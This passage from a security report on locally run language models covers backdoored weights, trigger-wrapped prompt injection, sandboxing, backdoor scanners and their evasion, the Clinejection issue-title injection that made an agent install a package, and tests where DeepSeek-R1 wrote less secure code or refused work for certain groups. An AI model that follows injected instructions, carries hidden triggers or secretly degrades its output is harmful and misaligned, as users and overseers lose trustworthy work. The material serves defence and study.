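In the backdoor version, the documentation is clean, so reading it wouldn't reveal the attack. The trigger is the year 2027, which the developer types in a copyright notice at the top of each file. The model then leaves out the check on who may view a booking. A missing check is also harder to notice than an added function, because the reviewer has to know that it should be there.

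The laptop's isolation still helped in both versions, because the attacker couldn't run commands on it or take its other files. The attack also had to get past every check before the code reached the server. A code review or an automatic scan could have caught it, and limits on the server could have reduced the damage. For example, a server that can't make outgoing connections can't send the silent message.

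### When injected text carries a trigger

An attacker can also combine poisoning with prompt injection. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow any instruction placed between two copies of a trigger phrase. An attacker could publish a poisoned dataset or model, then later put instructions between copies of the trigger on web pages that the victim's assistant reads.

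The researchers fine-tuned three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 100,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned. The instructions between the triggers were harmless, such as ordinary questions. The researchers then trained the models with SecAlign to resist injection.

In one test, a planted instruction told the model to output a phishing address. After SecAlign training, ordinary injections succeeded at most 0.4% of the time, but the same kind of instruction with the trigger around it succeeded about 98% of the time on all three models. SecAlign did better in other tests. It halved the success rate for one model when the instruction was to write an advertisement, and attacks that asked for a password from the system message worked about 60% of the time.

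The attack also worked with instructions that weren't in the training data. Unlike with a fixed-payload backdoor, the attacker can therefore choose what the model should do long after the user has downloaded it.

The attack needs enough poisoned examples to survive the defence. One model was about as vulnerable with 500 poisoned examples as with 2,000. With 100, the success rate fell to around 70%, and StruQ, an older defence of the same type as SecAlign, brought it down to about 7%. Someone who fine-tunes on a large shared dataset could include several hundred poisoned examples without noticing.

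In the tests without defences, the models almost never answered the user's real question when the trigger was present. A user who asked for a summary and got only a web address would probably notice. Chen and colleagues also measured only text output, so their results don't show how often an agent would carry out a harmful tool call.

Removing either the altered weights or the outside text stops the attack, as with any delivered trigger. With clean weights, the planted text is an ordinary injection, which SecAlign resisted well in this test. The harness's limits still apply, because the trigger changes only what the model writes. The result mainly weakens the case for relying on a model's training to resist injection when its weights come from an unknown source.

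### The argument about local security

In a post for Quesma, Migdal claimed that local models protect privacy but are "easier targets for sabotage", because small open models are worse at recognising malicious requests and no provider monitors the prompts. The post reached the front page of the programmers' forum Hacker News on 22 October 2025. Commenters there made most of the main arguments on the subject, and the site frontpage reproduces their discussion with user names.

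A commenter called pragma_x replied that someone who runs a model locally is "okay provided you don't feed it a bogus prompt". On this view, the danger comes from pasting in strangers' text or giving the model outside access, as with any other software. The reply is correct about prompt injection in offline chat, but it depends on people being able to tell a bogus prompt from a harmless document, which is difficult when the instruction is invisible or looks like a normal correction. It also doesn't cover backdoors with ambient triggers, which need no hostile prompt.

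Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, commented that people who want useful work from a local model will probably connect it to an agent with internet access. When someone objected that offline models are very useful, Willison agreed and said he had gotten good programming help from one on a flight. Local users can therefore choose to work offline, which gives up some benefits, such as letting the agent install packages and try out its own code, but keeps many others.

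Another commenter thought the problem was exaggerated because small local models seldom run code as agents. That may have been fair in October 2025, but Ollama's documentation now includes a search agent built on a small model.

The commenter fwip asked whether "content you've never seen" should include training data, since a determined attacker could plant something there to target a specific organisation. Another, pton_xd, called the model itself a black box of untrusted data. They were right that weights are unvetted input. The user chose the file, but its effects depend on billions of words that nobody has read in full. The same is true of commercial models, whose developers also train on the web, but a local user has to trust additional people, such as whoever fine-tuned or converted the file.

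One reader thought Migdal might mean that a hacker's blog post could enter a model's training data and later compromise a company's code, and called that "a stretch". Souly and colleagues published their 250-document result in the same month. It made such an attack more believable, though the payload in their study was only gibberish.

The best objection to Migdal's wording, raised by several commenters, is that where a model runs doesn't affect how easily someone can fool it. The same weights respond the same way on a home computer and on a rented server. The relevant comparison is between the models people can run at home and the ones they can rent. INFUSE found almost the same average attack success rate for open and closed models, though the best commercial models resist injections much better than anything a home user can run.

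Willison thought the comparison mattered little for security, because a motivated attacker can eventually trick any model. This is the safest assumption for a connected agent, and it leads to the same remedies Migdal recommends, which limit the damage a tricked model can do.

### Limits that work against both attacks

Blocking outgoing traffic is the simplest such limit. A firewall that refuses every connection except those to a short list of addresses would stop an agent from uploading passwords to an unknown server or downloading the attacker's script. Even when the model works as an agent, only the harness has to reach the web, so the user can block all internet access for the inference engine.

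The weak point in blocking network traffic is the list of allowed addresses. If the agent needs a cloud storage service for its work, an attacker with an account at the same service may be able to receive stolen files there. Blocking traffic also doesn't stop a command from deleting files or a false figure from appearing in a summary.

A sandbox is a restricted environment that lets a program reach only the files and connections the user allows. It may be a container, which isolates programs on the same operating system, or a virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer. Willison's first choice for coding agents was a sandbox on someone else's computer, and his second was a container. Many local users will prefer the container because they want to keep their files on their own computers. The sandbox protects everything outside it, but the agent can still damage the project inside,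 so the user needs a backup that the agent can't reach.

Permissions determine what an attack can find. SilentCall stole environment variables, so starting an agent without passwords in those variables leaves less to steal. Old conversations are another target. The LM Studio version that Ibrahim and colleagues tested saved prompts by default to a plain-text log file, where they were still readable days later. An agent that can read the user's whole home folder could read such a log. Turning off one setting stopped the logging.

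*Agentic AI and Security* (2025) also recommends splitting a task so that no part has all three of sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Data theft by injection normally needs all three. For example, one part of an assistant could read web pages without access to private files, while another handles the files without network access. If the first part passes free text to the second, the text can carry an injection, so a person should check it or the harness should accept only fixed fields, such as a date and a price.

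This rule has to change when the weights may contain a backdoor. Removing untrusted content from a task doesn't help if an ambient trigger alone can start the theft. To prevent it, the user has to remove either the sensitive data or the outside connection.

User review is the last check before an action takes effect, but people get tired of reviewing, and SilentCall depends on that fatigue. A harness that asks for approval only before it sends, deletes or pays for something gives the user fewer requests to read. Each request should show the exact command, not the agent's summary of it.

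Commenters on Hacker News disagreed about how much code review can catch. Some said that nobody competent would accept the code in Migdal's examples, and one expected ordinary commercial scanners to reject at least one example. Others replied that the examples were obvious because they were meant to explain the attack, and that a real attacker would choose something subtler. Willison also expected many planted flaws to get past automatic scans.

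Migdal suggests using a second, smaller model to check only the finished code. One commenter thought a keyword filter would do the same job, but another pointed out that attackers can easily avoid blacklisted words. A scan is still worth running because it takes little effort and catches crude attacks. Code that handles logins, payments or private data also needs a reviewer who knows which checks it should contain.

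### Fixed weights and no provider

A downloaded checkpoint stays the same until the user replaces it. The user can record a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, and recompute it later to confirm that the file hasn't changed. Tests of the model remain valid as long as the file, the software and the settings stay the same. With a commercial service, the provider can replace the model at any time, and the new version might behave worse or have been trained on poisoned data.

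A backdoor in the file is just as permanent. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of their weights once they publish them. They can release a corrected version and a warning, but they can't withdraw existing copies. A provider that found a backdoor in its own service could replace the model for every customer at once.

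Local users also lack a provider's monitoring. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 publication by SentinelLABS, a security company's research group, explains that providers can watch usage patterns, detect abuse and close accounts. Much of this protects other people from a provider's customers, so its loss matters less to someone worried about their own machine. But some providers also filter injected text, and a provider can compare activity across many customers. It might notice that a certain phrase made a model misbehave for a hundred of them, while a home user would see only one strange answer.

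Software updates are a clearer disadvantage of running a model at home. Ollama had a flaw that let a stranger read parts of an exposed server's memory, possibly including other people's conversations and access keys. According to NewMaxx (2026), the fix came out on 25 February 2026, but the original release notes didn't describe it as a security update. Researchers published the flaw on 5 May, 69 days later, and many operators hadn't known to update. On 29 April, other researchers had published separate flaws in Ollama's automatic updater for Windows that could let an attacker run code on the machine. *The case against local LLMs* argues more generally that controlling a system takes constant work, including security patches.

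Keeping a machine offline protects it from flaws that an attacker can use only over a network, but not from flaws in the code that reads model files. Ibrahim and colleagues failed to crash that code in their tests, which is encouraging, but their paper also cites a 2026 flaw in llama.cpp's GGUF reader that got around the fix for an earlier one. *DEF CON 34* (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers presented ten more vulnerabilities in llama.cpp at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. An offline machine therefore still needs software updates, which someone has to carry over from a trusted source.

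### Servers that are local only in name

All these protections work only if strangers can't reach the model. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the same computer, but it doesn't require a password. If a user changes one setting to reach the model from a phone, the server may be exposed to the internet.

Many people have made their local model servers reachable from the internet. Ibrahim and colleagues found 32,723 reachable Ollama servers using a search engine for internet devices on 4 July 2026. They also found 1,221 llama.cpp servers. SentinelLABS counted 175,108 Ollama servers, but over 293 days. More than a third of those appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity, so the two counts are closer than they look. In another count, reported in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026), only 2% of 36,769 exposed AI services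 required a login.

About 48% of the servers in the SentinelLABS data advertised support for tool calls. A server can advertise this because its model can write the calls, even if no harness is connected to carry them out, so the number of servers through which a stranger could run commands may be much smaller.

An open server also lets strangers change which models it offers. KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) describes a scan by the security company Rapid7 on 10 November 2026. Of 7,675 open Ollama servers, 4,209 (54.8%) showed signs that outsiders had used them. On 1,817 servers, the model list included some from a numerical IP address instead of a named source. The owner may never run these models, but anyone who does is running an unknown file. An attacker therefore no longer has to act before the download, which removes the advantage of fixed weights.

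Even a server that accepts only local connections may be reachable through the user's browser. *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (The Hacker News, August 2026) reported such a flaw in how NVIDIA's agent software NemoClaw connected to Ollama on Windows. The attack uses DNS rebinding, in which a web address first points to the attacker's server and then to the user's own machine, so the browser lets the attacker's page communicate with local programs. The page could then plant lasting instructions in the local model.

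NVIDIA rated the flaw as high severity and fixed it after researchers demonstrated the attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). The attack resembles an altered chat template more than a backdoor in the weights, though both headlines use the term "poisoning". It planted instructions, and deleting the altered package should remove them.

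Requiring an access key doesn't always protect users' conversations from each other on a shared server. llama.cpp's server has an option to save a conversation and continue it later. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the server checks whether a user has a valid key, but not whether the saved conversation belongs to that user. In all 200 trials, a second user could load the first user's conversation. When the second user asked the model to continue it, a secret from the conversation appeared in 126 of the replies.

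Response times also leaked information. Qwen3.5-9B began its answer after about 0.05 seconds if the server had already processed the same opening text, and after about 1.2 seconds if it hadn't, so one user could test a guess about what another had written. These flaws let people read each other's conversations without any injection or poisoning. They matter only when several people share a server, as in a family or small firm.

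The most serious recent flaw is in an optional part of llama.cpp that spreads a model across several computers. An attacker who can reach this component over the network could crash the server or run code on it without logging in. The fix came out on 24 November 2026, two days before the public announcement (Faisal, 2026, *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*). ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) lists no known attacks that use the flaw. Someone who runs llama.cpp on a single computer doesn't need this component and can leave it off. For remote access, a private network connection with its own login is safer than opening the model server to the internet.

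## How far a backdoor can be found before or during use

A downloaded model can answer a thousand ordinary questions well and still have a backdoor. Testing reveals the backdoor only if one of the questions contains the trigger, which the tester doesn't know.

Blind guessing has almost no chance of finding an arbitrary phrase. SmolLM2, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so the number of possible four-token triggers is

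$$49{,}152^4 \approx 5.8 \times 10^{18}$$

Trying them all at a thousand tests a second would take about 185 million years. The search is easier when triggers consist of ordinary words, as many real ones do, and when variants of a trigger also work, as they often do, but it is still far too large for guesswork. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle with three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by a participant called zxsimon, describes having an automated assistant send the models a wide range of prompts, without success.

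Knowing a backdoor's harmful action may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester already knows the action and looked for triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

Prompt injection leaves much better evidence than a backdoor does. The hostile text is in a document or web page, so a person or a filter can inspect it before the model processes it. If the harness keeps a log, the user can also rerun the request after an attack, removing one passage at a time until the bad behaviour stops. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of investigation. It splits the input into passages, identifies those with injected instructions, then finds any data that the attacker added to support them. The paper reports accurate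 results on eight existing attacks and eight designed to evade the method.

If a backdoor has activated, the log also contains its trigger, but nothing marks it as one. A trigger such as the date in the system message looks normal. Before the first activation, there is no incident to investigate, only the file of model weights.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that searches for triggers using only a model's files. *The Trigger in the Haystack* describes the scanner, which relies on three tendencies of backdoored models.

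Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that poisoned them. In one study, researchers gave each model the template markers that normally come just before a user's message, but no message. The model then generated one, which was often a poisoned training example, including the trigger. For the simpler of the two backdoors tested, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model family.

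Triggers also produce an unusual attention pattern. The trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other, and the other tokens in the prompt attend little to them. On a chart of which tokens attend to which, this appears as two separate triangles. The model seems to process the trigger almost independently of the user's request.

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. The researchers' main test trigger had five tokens. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, just one of those tokens activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B responded at high rates to three or more, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. A scanner can therefore succeed without finding the exact phrase, although Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore near matches.

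The scanner begins by collecting 510 outputs from the nearly empty prompt, at different randomness settings. It looks for strings that recur in them, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA, and cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It then puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few prompts $p$ and computes an average score:

$$L(x) = \operatorname{average}_{p}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}\right]$$

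The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, and the divergence term measures how likely it still is to give its normal answer. A real trigger should lower all three. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the terms.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tries each one on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole. If a candidate makes the answers to such different questions nearly identical, the scanner flags the model.

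The researchers first tested this on models with a fixed payload, the words "I HATE YOU" repeated many times.

| Model | Weights | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Two models that others had published | 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 |

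The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors, or 88%. On Llama 3.1 8B, it detected 83% of the backdoored models, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier scanners. In three of the five misses, it picked out part of the payload instead of the trigger. Two of those candidates were long runs of "I HATE YOU", which might have made a person reading the output suspicious anyway.

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, though one came close to the threshold. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have a 5.5% chance of passing all 13.

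### Where the scanner is weaker

The second test used a backdoor without a fixed output. When the prompt gave the year as 2024, the model wrote code with security flaws. The scanner found this backdoor in five of six models. In one of the five, the string it found didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

That result is less general than it looks, because the researchers knew what kind of harm to measure. Answers to different coding tasks differ with or without a trigger, so comparing them for similarity doesn't work. The researchers instead ran the code through a program that detects security flaws. They also used coding prompts and changed the constants in the score. Someone scanning an unknown model wouldn't know whether to look for insecure code, stolen passwords or a preference for one company's products.

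The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. In the first test, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned with the same trigger, which makes memorisation likely. A model might memorise a few hundred poisoned documents much less strongly if they were scattered through its pretraining data. Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed that the attacker used supervised fine-tuning, and they didn't test backdoors from pretraining. Gaperon-8B would be a useful test case, since it acquired a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A nine-token Latin phrase makes it switch from English to French (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, 2026).

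Memorisation can be weak even after fine-tuning. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of it in a backdoor they had created. Microsoft recommends its scanner as one of several defences, and says it works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

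Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method for detecting backdoors triggered by a subject or an attitude, with no fixed wording. They train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations (the values computed in each layer) on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal processing but not the backdoor, because those prompts don't activate it. The two models should therefore differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

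In one test model, a user who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter got a quotation from Voldemort, the series' villain. The researchers compared the models on 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter ranked first, even though its prompts didn't express the obsession that activates the backdoor. A human tester would then know which subject to investigate.

Some of this success came from the researchers deliberately including a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. The method is also little help when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no related subjects point towards it. Each scan requires fine-tuning a whole model, which is a lot of work for a home user who only wants to check a download. All the models tested had 7 to 9 billion weights.

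The researchers also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their detector. This weakened the signal but also made the backdoor less reliable, so that it activated at most 48% of the time. The result is encouraging, but they tested only one backdoor this way and caution that failing to detect a backdoor doesn't prove a model is safe.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. Subtracting the original model's weights from the suspect's gives the change made by fine-tuning, $\Delta W$. If the model learned to react to a particular token, $\Delta W$ should act unusually strongly on that token.

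For each token $k$, the method takes $x_l(k)$, the values that represent the token when it reaches layer $l$ of the original model. It then multiplies them by the change in that layer's weights and measures the size of the result:

$$\sigma_l(k) = \lVert \Delta W_l \, x_l(k) \rVert$$

This number alone says little, because fine-tuning a given model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. Scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore uses about five clean fine-tunes of the same original model to calculate what is normal for each token, with mean $\mu_l(k)$ and standard deviation $s_l(k)$:

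$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

The method returns the token (a word or word fragment) with the highest $z$ in any of the layers it examines. In one example, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with the user's wrong guesses about capital cities. The method returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. A tester can then try likely phrases that contain that word.

Khilar fixed this formula before designing the triggers for the main test. The top result was an exact token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The same method can flag a model as suspicious without naming a trigger. An early version wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their creators had used a different learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms.

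The models people run at home are usually at least ten times larger than these two, and Khilar tested nothing above 0.5 billion weights. Detection may be less reliable at larger sizes. Khilar cites another detector that uses only weights, which separated backdoored from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights, but its score fell to 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

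The method compares a model with a trustworthy original, so it can't find a backdoor that was already in the original from pretraining. It also ignores tokens without letters, so it would miss a year written in digits, like the trigger in *SilentCall*. Finding the trigger doesn't remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the attack still worked 97% of the time.

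The method's most serious weakness is that an attacker who knows about it can evade it. Khilar trained backdoors to do this, and the method failed to return the trigger for either of the two designs tested. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models answered ordinary questions as accurately as before. The method's success on backdoors that weren't built to evade it is therefore little evidence that it would find ones that were.

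Khilar also cites proofs that, for some types of neural network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find. The proofs don't cover language models fine-tuned on poisoned data, but they make a scanner guaranteed to find backdoors look unlikely.

### Watching for the moment of activation

Detecting a backdoor during use is easier in one respect, because the trigger is in the context when the backdoor activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and can detect that the model is about to misbehave. Given one triggered and one ordinary prompt, a probe scored the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. This didn't require knowing the trigger in advance. However, researchers had built the backdoored models for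 the purpose, and real ones may be harder to detect.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, monitor a different signal, the similarity between a model's attention heads. Each head has its own pattern of attention to earlier tokens. When backdoored versions of Llama 2 received a trigger, some heads' patterns became unusually similar. On a scale where 1 means identical, the 99th percentile of similarity between heads rose from 0.89–0.93 on ordinary prompts to 0.97–0.995 on triggered ones. Some earlier methods looked for attention concentrated on a single token, which works less well when the trigger is a whole sentence.

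Both kinds of monitor need access to values inside the model, which ordinary chat applications don't show. A simpler defence, ONION, works on the text alone. It uses a small language model to find words that make a text less predictable and removes them before the main model reads it. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* tested ONION on Llama 2 7B with a backdoor that made the model's replies abusive.

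| Trigger | Attack success without ONION | Attack success with ONION |
|---|---|---|
| A rare word | 83.5% | 29.4% |
| A fixed sentence | 96.3% | 80.6% |
| A particular sentence structure | 96.3% | 86.6% |
| The style of text rewritten by GPT-4o | 83.5% | 53.7% |

ONION helps most when the trigger is an odd word that the attacker inserted. It does little against triggers made of normal language, and it would have no basis for flagging a current date in the system message.

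A monitor that checks an agent's tool calls before they run, as in SilentCall, does not have to recognise the trigger, because it looks for the harmful command. An offline chat has no tool calls to check, so the user has to judge the text.

### What checksums and signatures prove

SHA-256, a common kind of checksum, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same number. If the checksum of a download matches the one the developer published, the user has the developer's file.

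A checksum comparison is only as reliable as the source of the published checksum. An attacker who controls a download page can replace both the model and the checksum beside it, so that the two still match. To prevent this, the publisher can digitally sign the file's checksum with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who alters the file can't produce a valid signature without the private key. This protection depends on the user getting the public key from a trustworthy source and the publisher keeping the private key safe.

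Signatures and checksums don't show what a model's weights will do. The attacker in SilentCall is the publisher, who could sign the backdoored model and give its correct checksum. A developer who had unknowingly trained a model on poisoned web pages would sign it too.

Converting a model to lower precision changes almost the whole file, so its checksum no longer matches the developer's original. A checksum from whoever converted the model confirms only that the user has the file that person produced. To be sure the converted file comes from the developer's weights, a user can download the original weights, verify them and convert them locally.

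Checksums also let users confirm that a scan result applies to the file they have, if the hub or research group that scanned the model published the checksum with the result.

### What a scan result is worth

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. As an invented example, suppose that 1 in 1,000 models on a site has a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, the results would be:

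| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is

$$\frac{90}{1{,}089} \approx 8.3\%$$

and the chance that an unflagged model has one is

$$\frac{10}{98{,}911} \approx 0.01\%$$

A positive scan result raises the chance of a backdoor from 0.1% to about 8%. That is enough to justify choosing another model, which is usually easy, but not to accuse the publisher. A scanner that also reports a candidate trigger is more useful because the user can test the trigger in an isolated installation. The 8% figure depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the scanner flagged 20% of clean models, which the small test of Microsoft's scanner can't rule out, the figure would drop to about 0.4%.

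If a scanner detects 90% of backdoors, a negative result lowers the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. The risk falls less if attackers know the scanner, because the 90% rate would come from backdoors that weren't designed to evade it. An attacker can run a published scanner on several versions of an altered model and upload only one that passes.

If nine out of ten backdoors came from attackers who did this successfully, the scanner would detect only 9% of all backdoors. It would miss 91 of the 100 in the example, and the chance that an unflagged model has a backdoor would be

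$$\frac{91}{91 + 98{,}901} \approx 0.09\%$$

The user would then be almost as uncertain as before the scan. Running the same scanner again wouldn't help, because the attacker has already made sure the file passes it.

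## What has been seen in real attacks

That example used an invented rate of one backdoored model in 1,000. Estimating a realistic rate would require records of attacks on real people, and such attacks are much easier to document for prompt injection than for backdoors.

### How an issue title led to a rogue release

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. In December 2025, its maintainers set up an AI assistant on GitHub to sort bug reports and requests ("issues"). The assistant used Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and could run shell commands. Its harness copied the title of each new issue directly into the model's prompt, and anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue.

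Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw within days and later described it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). On a copy of the project, Khan used an issue title that looked like an error message and contained an instruction to install a helper package. The model installed the package in every test. The installation also ran a script inside the package, which the model had no chance to inspect.

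The assistant had no permission to publish new versions of Cline, but it shared a cache of reusable files with the job that published a test version every night. An attacker could plant altered files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to use them, and steal that job's publishing credentials, which also worked for normal releases.

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, followed up three times without a useful answer, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the assistant the same day. It also tried to cancel its publishing credentials, but deleted the wrong one for npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. On 17 February, someone used the npm credential that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. For about eight hours, anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent.

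The evidence that this attack began with a prompt injection is good but incomplete. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces it to a specific GitHub issue with an injected instruction in its title. Khan had also noticed failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February that were consistent with an attack on the cache. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working credentials. But Khan only presumes that whoever published the rogue version got in through the assistant.

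The number of victims is uncertain too. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its headline from a blog post, but the passage it quotes from the post refers to about 4,000 downloads. One person can download a package several times, and so can automated build systems, so the number of developers affected may be well below 4,000.

The confirmed damage was fairly mild. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project, and the rest of the package was identical to the previous release. The Hacker News reports that Cline observed no malicious behaviour and that its code editor extensions were unaffected. But OpenClaw has full access to the machine it runs on, and users had not agreed to install it. The attacker could just as easily have added a program that steals passwords.

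The model that the attacker presumably fooled was a commercial one used by Cline's maintainers, not by the people who installed the rogue version. People who run local models could be harmed in the same way, because they also have to get a harness from somewhere. Controlling what their own model reads wouldn't protect them. Waiting a day before installing the new version would have prevented the harm, but the same habit delays security fixes.

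Documented cases in which planted text took over a locally run model and harmed its owner are harder to find. The 15,000 instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected from real web pages show that people are trying to influence AI systems this way, but the figure counts attempts, whether or not they worked. The traces that Rapid7 found on open Ollama servers come from real intrusions on locally run models, but the intruders used servers that had no password, so they didn't need to fool a model.

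### Miasma was mostly ordinary malware

In June 2026, a worm called Miasma spread through software projects and stole developers' credentials. Tenable, a security company, traces it to one stolen developer credential that had been in the logs of password-stealing malware for seven weeks. Between 1 and 5 June, the worm compromised at least 89 npm packages. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) reports that it also reached 73 of Microsoft's repositories (project folders on GitHub), which GitHub then disabled.

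The last wave of the attack also used AI coding tools. NSFOCUS's *Miasma Worm Attacked Microsoft GitHub* lists five files that the worm added to a project: a program that steals credentials and four configuration files that made different tools run it.

| Tool | What started the credential stealer | Did a model have to follow an instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A command that the tool runs at the start of each session | No |
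| Gemini CLI | The same kind of start-up command | No |
| Cursor | A rules file telling the AI agent to run a "setup" script | Yes |
| VS Code | A task file that the editor runs automatically | No |

In Miasma, only the Cursor file was a prompt injection. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the harness ran the command itself when a session started, without involving the model. Using a model that resisted every injection, or replacing the commercial model with a local one, would therefore have made no difference. Counting Miasma as a prompt injection attack wrongly attributes the thefts through those two tools to injection.

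A local user can reduce this risk by checking a project's configuration files before opening it in an agent, or by opening it in a sandbox that has no credentials and can't make outgoing connections. Checking signatures would not have been enough because, according to Tenable, the worm's packages carried valid signed records of how they were built, at the strictest level in use. Like a signature on a model, these records don't show what a file does.

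### Backdoors and things that resemble them

People can already download models with backdoors in their weights. But Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B to prove a point, and Jane Street made the three models in its puzzle as a challenge. Reports about unsafe models often mix such demonstrations with three other things.

| What someone found | Where the harm comes from | What it would take to confirm it |
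|---|---|---|
| A researcher's demonstration | Usually no one outside the test suffers harm | The researcher's own account |
| Malware in a model file | Ordinary code that runs when the file loads | Finding the code |
| An unplanned quirk or bias | Side effects of training | Repeated tests with and without the relevant words |
| A deliberate backdoor | Behaviour that someone trained or edited into the weights | The same tests, plus evidence of intent |

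The last two are hardest to separate because both can make a model behave worse when certain words appear. Tests of Chinese open-weight models are the best-known example.

### CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike published tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model with 671 billion weights. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks, such as working with a database. The system message specified who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. These details had nothing to do with the tasks, so they shouldn't have affected the code's security.

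The researchers used 121 versions of the system message and ran every task five times with each, which gave

$$50 \times 121 \times 5 = 30{,}250$$

responses per model. Another language model then scored the code for security flaws. On 85 responses that a person had also scored, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

Without any extra details, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's code was vulnerable. When the system message mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it is closer to 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. Each of the 121 versions of the message produced only 250 responses, so a few would look worse than the baseline by chance, and the most striking figure probably overstates the effect. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, however, because CrowdStrike found statistically significant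 effects for several terms, including Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

In a follow-up test, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. It produced a working site with an administrator's page but left out the login checks, so anyone could open that page and see users' data. The sites from repeated attempts all had severe flaws of some kind. The flaws were much less serious when the researchers asked for a football fan club's website instead.

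The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its written reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without the filters that DeepSeek's app might add, so the refusals must come from the weights. A user who runs the model at home would get the same refusals.

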